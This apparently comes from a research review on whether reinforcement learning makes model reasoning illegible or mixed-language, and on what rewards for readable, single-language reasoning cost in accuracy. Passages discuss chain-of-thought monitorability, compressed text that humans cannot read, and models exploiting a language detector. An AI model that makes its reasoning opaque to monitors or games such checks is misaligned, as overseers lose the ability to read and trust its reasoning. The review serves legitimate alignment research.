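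It also does not account for models that select from what people write. Suppose people solve a hard problem once in 1,000 attempts, and a model learns to write what they write when they succeed. Some of the chains would be lucky guesses, but all of them would be human text with its usual meaning. If the model were correct 90% of the time, its drift would be 2.3 nats. A model that wrote random nonsense half the time, and otherwise responded exactly as people do, would drift by at most 0.69 nats.

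The theorem also gives no estimate of how much reward would be lost under a cap. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge this and add that some tasks probably need only minimal drift for an acceptable score. The two examples above show how widely the loss can vary. A cap of 0.37 nats would limit the model that rarely slips to 99.9% accuracy, but it would limit accuracy on the hard problem to about 31%. Neither loss can be attributed to keeping the text readable, because the models could write only human text with or without the cap.

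Sullivan and Koller ran no experiment on this theorem, though they plan to add one. They suggest the theorem may explain DeepSeek's report that rewarding single-language reasoning lowered performance. But in a footnote they question whether language mixing counts as drift under their definition, since bilingual people do it too.

### Does drift come with novel tasks?

If reinforcement learning tends to stay near its starting point, the strange text needs further explanation. Sullivan and Koller hypothesise that it accompanies the discovery of new behaviour. When a model already solves a task occasionally, training only has to make the successful responses more common, which researchers call sharpening. A model that can't solve the task has to find a new approach, and because training doesn't reward ordinary wording, new ways of writing may arise along with it.

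Sullivan and Koller tested the idea on three base models, which had learned only to predict text. The task was GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems with worked solutions. The problems are hard for models this small, so they could serve as an inexpensive stand-in for difficult, novel tasks. Each model was trained separately by RLVR and by supervised fine-tuning, with five random seeds per method, for a total of 30 runs.

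To measure legibility, they cut each chain at ten points, from 0% to 90% of its length, and had three small instruction-trained models predict the final answer from each partial chain. The design borrows from Roytburg and colleagues' transfer test, but here the predicting models were not given the question, and a prediction counted as a success if it matched the answer of the model that wrote the chain, whether or not that answer was correct.

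| | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model: only first answer correct | 6% | 2% | 41% |
| Base model: last answer correct | 2% | 1% | 20% |
| Accuracy after RLVR | 23% | 12% | 79% |
| Accuracy after fine-tuning | 32% | 24% | 63% |
| Legibility gap, best checkpoints | −0.24 | −0.17 | +0.02 |
| Legibility gap, similar accuracy | −0.28 | −0.18 | +0.01 |

The legibility gap is the area under a curve showing RLVR legibility minus fine-tuning legibility at each cut, so a negative number means the RLVR chains were harder to follow. The gap was negative for Llama and Gemma, and there was almost no gap for Qwen. The fine-tuned versions of Llama and Gemma were also more accurate, which could have made their chains easier to predict, but the gap remained when Sullivan and Koller compared checkpoints with similar accuracy.

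Sullivan and Koller use the first two rows of the table as evidence that Qwen was sharpening existing behaviour. After answering a question, the base models made up further questions and answered those too, but only the last answer was scored. Qwen could therefore go from 20% to about 61% just by learning to stop, which accounts for roughly two-thirds of its improvement. Llama and Gemma had much less to gain this way. Sullivan and Koller infer that these two models had to discover new behaviour, and that their language drifted as a result.

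They also had models from the other four seeds read each run's chains. For Llama and Gemma, RLVR models understood one another's chains less well than fine-tuned models did, but for Qwen they understood them better. The Llama and Gemma results suggest that each RLVR run drifted in its own direction. If so, even a model with the same training might be a poor monitor or step grader. However, the fine-tuned models had all imitated the same solutions, which could also explain why they understood one another's chains better.

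The sample chains are much milder than the garbled text people worry about. Sullivan and Koller contrast them with an extract from GPT-5's reasoning that includes the line "Ear illusions." In a problem about a $100 dog-grooming bill, the RLVR-trained Llama wrote that the dog cost $100, then correctly gave the discounted grooming price as $70. In a problem that required adding Lily's 50 friends to Amy's 70, Gemma wrote that Lily had 50 + 50 = 100 friends, added 20, and reached the correct total of 120. Like the digit-cancelling solution, these chains are easy to read but contain false steps.

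The comparison was between two kinds of training, so it can't show how far either moved the text from where it started. Fine-tuning on tidy worked solutions may have made chains unusually predictable. RLVR chains might also score lower simply because they restate the facts of the problem and reach the useful calculation later.

A low starting score doesn't prove that a task needs new behaviour. Llama's base model got the first or last answer right on 8% of problems. The smaller of the two group sizes that Sullivan and Koller tried in training was 64 attempts. If the model had an 8% chance on every problem, a group of that size would include at least one success 99.5% of the time. Training could then triple the score by making existing solutions more common. Sullivan and Koller call their measure a rough estimate.

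A better test is whether a model can solve a problem in at least one of many attempts. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, ran this test on a model of similar size, OLMo-2-1B, using the same word problems. RLVR raised first-attempt accuracy from 58.0% to 61.3%. Given 256 attempts per problem, the model already solved 94.5% of problems at the start of training, and this rose to 96.9%. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) reports that, across several model families, base models solve more problems than their RLVR-trained versions when both have enough attempts.

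Reinforcement learning can produce new abilities. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes a family of synthetic programming puzzles that a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model never fully solved in 128 attempts. After training in stages, the model solved all of them. A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), concludes that new behaviour is most likely to appear near the edge of what the base model can do. The puzzles would be a better test of the drift hypothesis than GSM8K because the ability they require is clearly new to the model.

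Qwen also differs from the other models in ways unrelated to novelty. In *OctoThinker* (2025), reinforcement learning made a 3-billion-parameter Llama model repeat itself until it reached its length limit, while a Qwen model of the same size kept reasoning coherently. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that a mathematics-focused Qwen model improved even with random rewards, whereas a Llama model gained little or got worse. The paper suggests that Qwen may have seen test problems during its earlier training. The Qwen family may also start reinforcement learning with a more stable way of writing out mathematics.

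The order of the other two models doesn't fit the hypothesis neatly. The task was harder for Gemma than for Llama, so if novelty alone caused drift, Gemma should have drifted more, but it drifted less. Sullivan and Koller explain that a model that rarely succeeds receives few useful updates and so can't change much. That is plausible, but three models are too few to test both the hypothesis and the exception. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that they used only small models and a single dataset.

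### What the odd text might be doing

How much capability a model loses when odd text is removed from its reasoning depends on whether that text helps it. The odd text may be a more efficient way to express ideas. In *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language*, Zhu, Peng and colleagues (2026) told models to compress documents without regard for human readability. The output mixed languages, symbols, emojis and abbreviations. By their measure, it kept 99.5% of the meaning at 27.9% of the original length. University students answered questions less accurately from the compressed text than from the original, while Gemini 3.1 Pro remained highly accurate.

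If reasoning could be compressed that much, writing it out in full would take about 3.6 times as many tokens. If this explanation is right, banning odd text would lower scores most where reasoning chains have a strict length limit. With enough extra tokens, the model should recover much of the loss, so the ban would mainly increase computation.

Zhu and colleagues showed that such text is possible, but they obtained it by prompting, and they compressed documents instead of reasoning. Their results also suggest that the savings have limits. Strong compression often made the reading model reason for longer before answering. Accuracy also depended on which model had compressed the documents. GPT-5.4 answered 94% of one set of questions correctly from the original documents, 93% from its own compressed versions and 71% from versions written by another model, Kimi.

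Another possibility is that the odd text consists of useless habits that training reinforced by accident. GRPO reinforces a stray phrase in a successful chain as much as the step that solved the problem. Over many questions, this accidental reinforcement should roughly average out. But if the phrase becomes so common that it occurs in every chain in a group, its advantages add up to zero, and the reward no longer discourages it. Several of the published Llama chains begin one sentence after another with "The number of", which could be such a habit.

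Training a model without useless habits shouldn't reduce its performance, and might even save tokens. Removing those habits from a finished model is riskier, because the model may have come to rely on text that follows its usual pattern. Jose's 2025 paper found that performance fell considerably when he removed the illegible parts of chains of thought, and Sullivan and Koller cite this as evidence that illegible text is useful. But performance could have fallen only because the finished model had come to depend on those parts.

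Korbak and colleagues suggest that the wording may also drift simply because the reward doesn't require it to stay readable. They argue that on hard enough problems a model has to use its chain of thought as working memory, so the text must carry information, but people don't have to be able to decode it. The text stays readable because the model picked up the habit of ordinary language from its original training data, and this habit could weaken as reinforcement learning continues.

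If reasoning text drifts only because training puts no pressure on it to stay readable, many wordings should work equally well, including readable ones, and a modest reward for readability should barely reduce capability. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) cites an experiment on a small model that fits this prediction. Rewarding only accuracy reduced language consistency to zero, and adding a reward for consistency repaired it with no loss of accuracy. It is less clear whether such repairs last. Anwar and colleagues have not yet established how well the gains from their own method survive continued training.

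Sullivan and Koller's hypothesis fits this explanation better than it fits their warning about performance. They describe drift as a side effect of discovering new behaviour. If the new behaviour earns the reward and the odd wording only accompanies it, a developer could discourage the wording without losing the behaviour.

Preventing drift towards a more familiar language may reduce capability more. *Cross-lingual Collapse* (2025) trained models by GRPO on mathematics problems in Chinese, Korean and Ukrainian, and found that their reasoning reverted to the language that had dominated their original training data. A model that reasons better in English than in Ukrainian would perform worse if it had to stay in Ukrainian. That loss would reflect its weakness in Ukrainian, and wouldn't show that readable reasoning reduces capability in general.

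Comparing companies' models is a poor way to choose between these explanations, because training that appears to reward only outcomes may also reward or penalize the reasoning text itself. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Anthropic accidentally exposed the reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview to the training signal in about 8% of episodes. That model's readable reasoning is therefore weak evidence that outcome training doesn't change the language models reason in.

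A more informative experiment would train the same model on a novel task with and without a readability reward, under several length limits. If odd text is efficient, the readable model should score lower under tight limits and catch up as they loosen. If odd text is a useless habit or random drift, the two models should score about the same under loose limits, and the odd text should give no advantage under tight ones.

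## Training with a reward for staying in one language

In a simpler version of this experiment, several teams trained the same model with and without a reward for reasoning in one human language, then compared the scores.

### How the reward works

*DeepSeek-R1* adds the language-consistency reward directly to the other rewards, as the last term here:

total reward = accuracy reward + format reward + (words in the target language / all words in the chain)

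Suppose a right answer earns a reward of 1 and every chain has the correct format, so all chains get the same format reward. The model writes four chains for an English question, and only one reaches the right answer.

| Chain | Accuracy + language | Advantage, accuracy reward only | Advantage with language reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 10% Chinese | 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 | +1.7 | +1.7 |
| Wrong, all English | 0 + 1.0 = 1.0 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
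| Wrong, all English | 0 + 1.0 = 1.0 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| Wrong, 10% Chinese | 0 + 0.9 = 0.9 | −0.6 | −0.7 |

The correct mixed-language chain scores well above the wrong English ones, and the language reward hardly changes what the model learns from this question. A correct chain with no English would still score 1, the same as a wrong chain written entirely in English.

The language reward has much more influence when all four answers are wrong. The totals are then 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 0.9. The accuracy reward is the same for every answer, so on its own it would teach the model nothing. But GRPO divides each total's difference from the mean by the standard deviation, which is only 0.05 here, so the English chains get an advantage of +1 and the mixed chains get −1. The same happens when all four answers are right. Much of the training toward a single language therefore comes from questions that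 are too hard or too easy for the accuracy reward to teach the model anything.

### DeepSeek's test on a smaller model

In the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the 2025 Nature version of its paper, DeepSeek compares reinforcement learning with and without the language reward. It ran both for about 5,000 steps on R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model it had trained to imitate R1's style of reasoning. This model also mixed languages during reinforcement learning.

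Language consistency gradually deteriorated without the reward and stayed stable with it. DeepSeek describes the mathematics scores as comparable and the coding scores as slightly lower with the reward. It published the results as three graphs with no table of final scores, so the available numbers are rough limits, read here from the labels on the axes:

| Measure | Range of the graph, both runs |
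|---|---|
| Words in the target language | about 86% to 100% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | about 38% to 50% |
| AIME (mathematics) | about 45% to 62.5% |

The coding loss must be less than about 12 points, because both curves, including any improvement during training, fit within that range. The word "slight" suggests that the loss was much smaller. Even so, a 2-point loss would be at least a sixth of any gain that fits on the graph.

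The unconstrained model still wrote roughly 86% or more of its words in the target language, so the reward had little language mixing to correct. A model that mixed languages more might lose more capability when trained to stop. DeepSeek didn't publish the same comparison for R1 itself, which has 671 billion parameters and went through far more reinforcement learning, so it had more opportunity to start mixing languages.

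"Comparable" mathematics scores could also hide a real difference. AIME has 30 problems, so each one is worth 3.3 percentage points. If a model attempts each problem once and gets 60% right, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 30), or about 9 points. The difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 13 points, which is large enough to hide almost any plausible loss in accuracy.

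Repeated attempts reduce this error. If a model has a 95% chance of solving each of 12 problems, a 50% chance on another 12, and a 10% chance on the last 6, its expected score is 60%. Luck in the attempts alone gives a standard error of 6.8 points with one attempt per problem and 0.8 points with 64. DeepSeek usually makes 64 attempts per problem on AIME and 8 on LiveCodeBench, but it doesn't say whether it did so in this test.

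More attempts can't remove the error that comes from the examiners' choice of 30 problems. In this example, that choice adds another 5.9 points of error if the aim is to predict performance on similar exams. Comparing both models on the same problems removes most of this error, because an unusually hard exam lowers both scores. If the reward's effect varied between problems with a standard deviation of 10 points, the standard error of the difference between the two models would be about 2.2 points, down from 13.

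Neither method accounts for random variation between training runs. Two runs with identical rewards can end with different scores because they sample different chains of thought, and DeepSeek plots only one curve for each condition. The test is good evidence against a large loss in mathematics performance on this model, but it can't distinguish a 1-point loss from no loss.

### R1's scores at each stage

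DeepSeek also published scores for three intermediate versions of R1, called Dev1, Dev2 and Dev3. The language reward first appears in Dev2.

| | R1-Zero | Dev1 | Dev2 | Dev3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest training | Outcome rewards | Imitation of conversational chains | Reinforcement learning with language reward | Imitation of reasoning and general text | Reinforcement learning with language, helpfulness and safety rewards |
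| AIME 2024 | 77.9% | 59.0% | 74.0% | 78.1% | 79.8% |
| Chinese mathematics olympiad | 88.1% | 58.0% | 73.9% | 77.3% | 78.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 75.8% | 66.1% | 70.7% | 71.2% | 71.5% |
| LiveCodeBench | 50.0% | 57.5% | 63.5% | 64.6% | 65.9% |
| Codeforces rating | 1444 | 1534 | 1687 | 1746 | 2029 |

Dev1 scores 18.9 points lower than R1-Zero on AIME. The language reward did not cause this gap, because Dev1 was trained only by imitation, without reinforcement learning. DeepSeek attributes the gap to the small size of the dataset. The AIME score rose by 15 points in the next stage, when DeepSeek introduced the language reward, because that stage also rewarded correct answers.

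R1-Zero and Dev2 are a fairer comparison because each had one long stage of reinforcement learning. Dev2 scored 3.9 points lower on AIME and 14.2 lower on the Chinese olympiad, but 13.5 higher on LiveCodeBench. A uniform loss in capability from readable reasoning would not explain both the lower and the higher scores.

DeepSeek also used more computation to train R1-Zero than Dev2. According to the Nature supplement, R1-Zero took 101,000 GPU hours, compared with 41,000 for R1's whole training process. Late in training, DeepSeek raised R1-Zero's limit to 65,536 tokens per chain, and the model's performance jumped. The limit stayed at 32,768 in the stage that produced Dev2. Dev2 might have matched R1-Zero in mathematics with the same computation and token limit.

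The later columns don't isolate the effect of the language reward either. To make Dev3, DeepSeek retrained the base model on a new set of examples instead of continuing from Dev2. It then trained R1 with helpfulness and safety rewards as well.

### Keeping a model in its weaker language

Capability losses are much larger when the model reasons poorly in the target language. In *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025), a revised version of *Cross-lingual Collapse*, Park, Kim and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B on grade-school word problems translated into Ukrainian. Training for accuracy alone raised the model's score from 53.8% to 70.9%, but the model almost completely stopped reasoning in Ukrainian.

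They then tried several ways to keep the chains in Ukrainian:

| Training | Accuracy | Words in Ukrainian | Share of gain forfeited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy reward only | 70.9% | 0.3% | None |
| Reward of 0.5 × share of Ukrainian words | 62.5% | 81.6% | 49% |
| Bonus of 0.5 if at least half the words are Ukrainian | 62.1% | 85.0% | 51% |
| Discarding chains that are mostly English | 63.8% | 88.0% | 42% |
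| Less random sampling during training | 65.6% | 81.2% | 31% |
| Training in four languages at once | 63.5% | 79.6% | 43% |

The proportional reward lowered the score by 8.4 points. The test has 1,319 problems, so even with one attempt at each, the drop is more than four standard errors. Chance in the test is very unlikely to explain it, although chance in training could have affected its size.

The method with the smallest capability loss in the table used no language reward. Park and colleagues lowered the sampling temperature, which makes a model choose unlikely tokens less often. The model then had fewer chances to produce a correct answer using English and learn to keep using it. However, on MATH500, a harder set of problems, this change lowered accuracy from 47.6% to 37.4%.

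These losses most likely occurred because the model was much better at mathematics in English. Before training, it solved about 80% of the English versions of the word problems, 26 points more than in Ukrainian. Accuracy-only training let it use this ability on Ukrainian questions. Park and colleagues found direct signs of this in OLMo-2, a 7-billion-parameter model they trained on Chinese questions. At first, it could solve 35.8% of the problems in English but not in Chinese. After training, when it answered Chinese questions in English, that share fell to 9.9%.

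The size of the language reward determines whether switching to English increases the model's total reward. In the Ukrainian experiment, a chain of thought entirely in Ukrainian earned a reward of 0.5, and a correct answer earned 1. Switching to English would therefore increase the average reward only if it raised accuracy by more than 50 percentage points. It raised accuracy by about 26 points, so reasoning in Ukrainian earned more reward on average despite being less accurate.

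In some cases in the same study, the model stayed in the language of the question without a reward for doing so, and staying in that language did not lower its accuracy. Accuracy-only training on Chinese questions raised the Llama model's score by 7.4 points while 94.1% of its words remained Chinese. Larger models did not always stay in the language of the question. An 8-billion-parameter Llama did so in Chinese and Korean, but the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2, which had been trained mainly on English text, switched almost entirely to English in both cases.

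A small Qwen model trained on Korean word problems wrote 94% of its words in Korean. When Park and colleagues added harder mathematics to the training, the Korean share fell to 14.5% and accuracy on MATH500 rose from 27.1% to 46.7%. The harder data alone could have raised the score, so the 19.6-point rise does not measure how much accuracy the model lost by reasoning in Korean. With the easier training data, adding a language reward lowered the model's score on a Korean general-knowledge test from 31.5% to 31.0%. Guessing scores 25% on this four-option test, so the small drop is weak evidence of how the reward affects capability.

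### Making the weaker language stronger

Some of this loss may be avoidable if training also improves reasoning in the target language. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Think Natively* with a method called M-Thinker. Another model, DeepSeek-V3, compares the intermediate results in each reasoning chain with those in one of the trained model's own correct English solutions to the same problem. It scores the overlap from 0 to 1, and this score is called the alignment reward.

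M-Thinker's language rule is much stricter than DeepSeek's:

reward = −1, if the format is wrong or a detector finds any other language

reward = accuracy × (1 + alignment), otherwise

In M-Thinker, a correct chain with an alignment of 0.7 gets a reward of 1.7, a wrong chain in the right language gets 0, and a correct chain that mixes languages gets −1. M-Thinker therefore ranks a wrong answer in the right language above a correct answer that mixes languages, while DeepSeek's reward ranks them the other way.

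Zhang and colleagues trained models on Japanese, Korean, French, Portuguese and Thai questions, then tested them in these and five other languages. The test was MMATH, a set of 374 mathematics problems. These are the averages over all ten languages for their 7-billion-parameter model:

| Training | Accuracy | Responses in the right language |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only, before reinforcement learning | 56.2% | 31.4% |
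| Accuracy reward only | 65.4% | 18.2% |
| Small language bonus | 58.6% | 75.1% |
| M-Thinker, one round | 58.9% | 96.9% |
| M-Thinker, two rounds | 65.0% | 95.5% |

After two rounds of training, M-Thinker stayed in the right language almost all the time and scored higher than before training, which supports the claim of better reasoning with near-complete consistency. But the accuracy-only model had just one round, on the same questions as M-Thinker's first. After one round each, M-Thinker scored 6.6 points lower, a loss of 71% of the gain. It needed a second round to recover nearly all of that loss, and a second round would probably have improved the accuracy-only model too.

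In an experiment on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, training for accuracy alone produced an average accuracy of 50.0% across ten languages. Adding the strict language rule reduced this to 35.8%. On the five languages used in training, accuracy fell from 50.0% to 31.7%. Adding the alignment reward as well raised the ten-language average to 39.9%, recovering less than a third of the loss.

The small language bonus in the table was 0.1, and a right answer earned 0.9, so reasoning in English would earn a higher average reward if it raised accuracy by more than about 11 percentage points. With this bonus, the 1.5-billion-parameter model never answered consistently in any of the five training languages. The 7-billion-parameter model did so more than 90% of the time in four of them, but never in Korean. At the start, only 0.6% of its responses to Korean questions were in Korean, so it rarely produced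 a Korean reasoning chain for the bonus to reinforce.

Automatic detectors can also overstate language consistency. Human reviewers checked 200 responses from each final M-Thinker model and found language mixing in 29% of the 1.5-billion-parameter model's responses and 7% of the larger model's. In *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained their own version of M-Thinker and found it more prone to exploiting the language check than their method was.

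Their alternative is to change the language gradually. They translate 30% of the steps in English solutions and train a model to imitate these mixed chains. During reinforcement learning, a correct answer earns 1, plus a bonus of 0.1 if the share of its steps in the target language meets a threshold. The threshold starts at 10%. Every 40 training steps, it rises by 10 percentage points, to a maximum of 95%, if at least 90% of the correct chains meet it. Wrong answers receive no language bonus, so the model can't earn it just by writing in Thai.

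On the same MMATH problems, Wang and colleagues compared this method with a fixed language bonus, their version of M-Thinker, and accuracy-only training. Averaging their published scores over the five languages gives:

| Training | 4-billion-parameter model | 8-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy reward only | 32.9% | 40.0% |
| Fixed language bonus | 26.8% | 31.8% |
| M-Thinker, as retrained by Wang and colleagues | 35.2% | 38.8% |
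| Gradual change | 33.0% | 38.3% |

The gradual method did not lower the score on the smaller model but lowered it by 1.8 points on the larger one. It kept about 97% of reasoning steps in the target language on both. M-Thinker beat accuracy-only training by 2.3 points on the smaller model, although about 14% of its steps were still in another language. Differences of a point or two mean little here because the published score averages four groups of problems, two of which are AIME exams with only 30 problems each.

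The fixed bonus lowered scores on both models, and weakness in the target language can't fully explain the drop. On English questions, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 39.8% with the fixed bonus and 46.1% without it. The language rule should have been easy to follow in English, so the model had apparently learned less mathematics overall. The gradual method avoided most of this loss, scoring 45.0%.

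*LANG*, another 2026 method, gives the model hints in the target language during training. The paper reports large improvements over a plain language reward in the share of answers that are both correct and in the right language. This measure is useful for a product that has to answer in Thai, but it can't show whether staying in one language lowers accuracy, because a model trained only for accuracy would score zero if it solved every problem in English.

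### Recipes with no unconstrained comparison

In *Budget Alignment*, Chen, Qi and colleagues (2025) started from R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the same model DeepSeek tested. They trained it to imitate 817 reasoning chains in several languages, then used reinforcement learning on mathematics. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0.2 each for correct language and correct format. They tested the model in Japanese, French and Spanish on four sets of questions, giving 12 combinations.

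In 9 of the 12, the final model was both more accurate than the original and better at staying in the right language. For example, its first-attempt accuracy on Japanese AIME problems rose from 4.4% to 17.9%. But the original model hadn't received the new mathematics training, and the article, a self-described work in progress, doesn't include a version trained for accuracy alone. The results show that a small amount of data can improve both accuracy and language consistency, but not how much more accurate the model could have become without the language requirement.

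Accuracy fell on Spanish AIME problems, where the original model had reasoned in English. Chen and colleagues think the model knew English stock phrases such as "let x be" better than their Spanish equivalents. Results on medical questions were also poor. With ten attempts per question, the Japanese score fell from 75.9% to 58.3%. The researchers attribute the poor medical results to training that rewarded only mathematics. If so, reasoning in Japanese did not cause the whole drop.

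Mistral, a French AI company, used a lighter version of the reward for its first reasoning model. In early runs without a language constraint, the model often mixed English, Chinese and Russian words, though the text was still coherent. The company translated 10% of its English problems into six other languages and added 0.1 to the reward if the problem, reasoning and answer were all in the same language, compared with 0.9 for a right answer (*Magistral*, 2025).

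Mistral says that this nearly eliminated language switching while maintaining performance on reasoning tasks. It gives no scores for a matching run without the bonus, so performance could have dropped by a few points. The model also reasoned in languages outside the translated set, which suggests that it had learned a general rule about matching the user's language.

*MAI-Thinking-1*, a June 2026 technical report from Microsoft AI, describes a model that learned to reason by reinforcement learning without first imitating any reasoning chains. As its chains grew longer, the model began mixing foreign words into them. The language mixing coincided with a growing mismatch between the system that generated the chains and the system that trained on them, which eventually made training unstable.

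Rare words could plausibly cause this trouble. The two systems calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token, and training depends on their ratio. If one system gives a foreign word a probability of 0.001% and the other 0.003%, the ratio is off by a factor of three. The same absolute difference would hardly matter for a word with a probability of 90%.

Microsoft's reward counts foreign words instead of calculating their share:

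language reward = 0.5 × max(1 − 0.005 × number of non-English words, 0)

Microsoft's version lowers the reward by 0.0025 for each foreign word, until it reaches zero at 200 words. Forty foreign words therefore lower the reward by 0.1 in a chain of any length. Under DeepSeek's formula, they would lower it by 0.1 in a 400-word chain but only 0.01 in a 4,000-word chain. Microsoft also found that excluding the least likely tokens during sampling was similarly effective at preventing isolated foreign words.

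Microsoft AI also shows how the model's reasoning changed during training, using an AIME problem whose answer is the sum of three values of k. An early version of the model guessed the values 40, 152 and 512 from numbers in the question and answered 704. A later version derived four candidates, 8, 32, 200 and 512, and checked each one. It rejected 512 because one of the resulting solutions was negative, and correctly answered 240.

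On another problem, the early version wrongly assumed that cubing never maps two different remainders to the same result, while the later one identified the correct pattern. On a third, the later version expressed doubt about its argument and tested it on a one-square grid. All of these excerpts are in English, and the later ones contain much better steps for a grader to check. On programming tasks, later versions also ran unit tests more regularly and gathered more evidence before editing code.

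The final model scored 97.0% on AIME 2025, so a model can be rewarded for using English and still be strong at mathematical reasoning. But Microsoft published no accuracy comparison with and without that reward, and the excerpts are selected examples. If foreign words destabilised training, removing them could have raised the final score. They were correlated with the instability, but longer chains could have caused both.

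### Why the results differ in sign

Whether a language requirement appears to help or harm depends largely on the comparison. Every constrained run in this table beat the model before reinforcement learning, but most fell short of accuracy-only training:

| Run | Before | Accuracy only | With language requirement | Change from before | Change from accuracy only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues, Ukrainian, proportional reward | 53.8% | 70.9% | 62.5% | +8.7 | −8.4 |
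| Zhang and colleagues, 1.5 billion parameters, language rule alone | 23.5% | 50.0% | 35.8% | +12.3 | −14.3 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 7 billion, M-Thinker, one round | 56.2% | 65.4% | 58.9% | +2.7 | −6.6 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 7 billion, M-Thinker, two rounds | 56.2% | 65.4% | 65.0% | +8.8 | −0.4 |
| Wang and colleagues, 8 billion, fixed bonus | 25.0% | 40.0% | 31.8% | +6.8 | −8.2 |
| Wang and colleagues, 8 billion, gradual change | 25.0% | 40.0% | 38.3% | +13.3 | −1.8 |
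| Wang and colleagues, 4 billion, gradual change | 20.6% | 32.9% | 33.0% | +12.4 | +0.1 |

The last column measures how much capability is lost by keeping the reasoning readable. The column before it mostly shows that reinforcement learning improves capability. For the two gradual runs, that figure is only approximate, because they started from a model that had been prepared differently.

The remaining variation in these losses depends partly on how far the language requirement moves the model from what it would otherwise do. DeepSeek's unconstrained model already wrote at least about 86% of its words in the target language, and the requirement reduced its performance only slightly. The Ukrainian model had moved almost entirely to English, in which it was far more accurate, and the requirement lowered its score by 8.4 points. The quality of the training also matters, because the gradual method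 moved models from mostly English to mostly another language with little loss.

The large losses come mainly from making a model give up its best language, so they are a poor estimate of how much capability a model would lose from step supervision in English. DeepSeek's small experiment and the Mistral and Microsoft models are closer to that situation. Only DeepSeek published a comparison, which showed a slight loss in programming and no clear loss in mathematics.

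## Forcing a trained model to reason in one language

Researchers can test a finished model by restricting the language it may use while it answers questions, which takes less compute than training a model twice. The model doesn't change, so any difference in score comes from the restriction or from chance. Average losses in these tests reach about 15 percentage points, far more than the slight loss DeepSeek found when it trained with a language reward. But these losses are harder to interpret, because the model has had no practice working under the restriction.

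### How masking works

The strictest version of this test is constrained decoding. To pick each token, a model normally scores every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. Under constrained decoding, a program first sets the score of every token in the unwanted language to minus infinity, which makes its probability zero. The probabilities of the remaining tokens rise proportionally to total 100%, and the model picks from those tokens.

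Suppose a model is explaining in Chinese why it can't divide by zero, and treat each word as one token:

| Next word | Usual probability | With English masked |
|---|---|---|
| English "undefined" | 60% | 0% |
| Chinese for "meaningless" | 25% | 62.5% |
| Chinese for "not yet defined" | 10% | 25% |
| Chinese comma | 5% | 12.5% |

With greedy decoding, the model would write "undefined" without the mask and the Chinese for "meaningless" with it. Later text depends on that word, so blocking it can change the rest of the solution, for better or worse. If the model's first choice is already an allowed word, the mask changes nothing.

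The mask usually leaves the model a likely alternative. In *Language Confusion Gate*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied points in translation tasks where Qwen3-8B might slip into the wrong language. A token in the wrong language was the model's first choice at 57% of these points, but a token in the right language was among its top three at 99% of them.

### Chinese-only reasoning in QwQ-32B-Preview

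Li and colleagues blocked English in the output of QwQ-32B-Preview, the model that mixed languages most in their counts. They exempted mathematics, which their program identified by its brackets, so the model could still write formulas. Restricting the model to Chinese lowered its score on the Chinese version of MATH500 by 5.6 points, from 90.6% to about 85%. A paired t-test, which compares the two results problem by problem, gave p = 0.0017, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

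The net loss was 28 problems out of 500, but the mask changed more results than that. If each problem is scored as right or wrong, this p-value implies that about 80 results changed, roughly 54 from right to wrong and 26 from wrong to right. Some of the mask's effect was therefore like having the model attempt the problem again.

The restriction helped on Gaokao Cloze, a set of 118 fill-in-the-blank math problems from the Chinese college entrance exam. Li and colleagues think it helped because the model is better at these problems in Chinese, probably having trained on many of them in that language. Without a mask, the model scored 87.7% on the Chinese versions and 84.3% on the English ones, a difference of four problems. They conclude that the model habitually switches to English, even where English makes it less accurate.

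The model switched to Chinese on only 3 of the 500 English MATH500 problems. Li and colleagues used greedy decoding, so masking Chinese would change an answer only if the model's first choice for some word was Chinese. The mask could therefore change the score by at most 0.6 points. An English-only rule would have almost no effect on this model's accuracy on English questions, but this is little evidence about whether mixing helps.

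Without masking, the model scored 92.6% on the English version of MATH500, where it reasoned almost entirely in English. It scored 2 points lower on the Chinese version with mixed reasoning and 7.6 points lower with Chinese-only reasoning. On Gaokao Cloze, Chinese-only reasoning did better than the usual mixture. The model did best on both tests when it kept to its stronger language for those problems, so mixing may have helped on the Chinese MATH500 mainly by letting it use some English. Translation could also explain part of the pattern, since the model did better on both sets of problems in the language they were first written in.

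### Predicting which switches help

Li and colleagues then tried to keep the useful switches and block the harmful ones. To tell them apart, they changed a single decision about whether to switch languages in a solution, either blocking a switch the model was about to make or forcing one where both languages were plausible. They let the model finish the solution with and without the switch and compared the answers. They counted a switch as beneficial if only the answer with it was right, harmful if only the answer without it was right, and neutral otherwise.

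They labelled 2,670 possible switches this way for Gaokao Cloze. About 76% were neutral, 14% beneficial and 10% harmful. Even the beneficial and harmful labels don't show that the choice of language mattered, because changing any word can lead the model to a different answer.

They used the labels to train a probe, a small neural network that reads the model's internal activity and predicts the effect of a switch. While the model reasons, the program blocks switches the probe predicts will be harmful and forces ones it predicts will be beneficial. This raised accuracy by 2.92 points on Gaokao Cloze and 1.62 points on MATH500, averaged over five random divisions of the problems into training and test sets.

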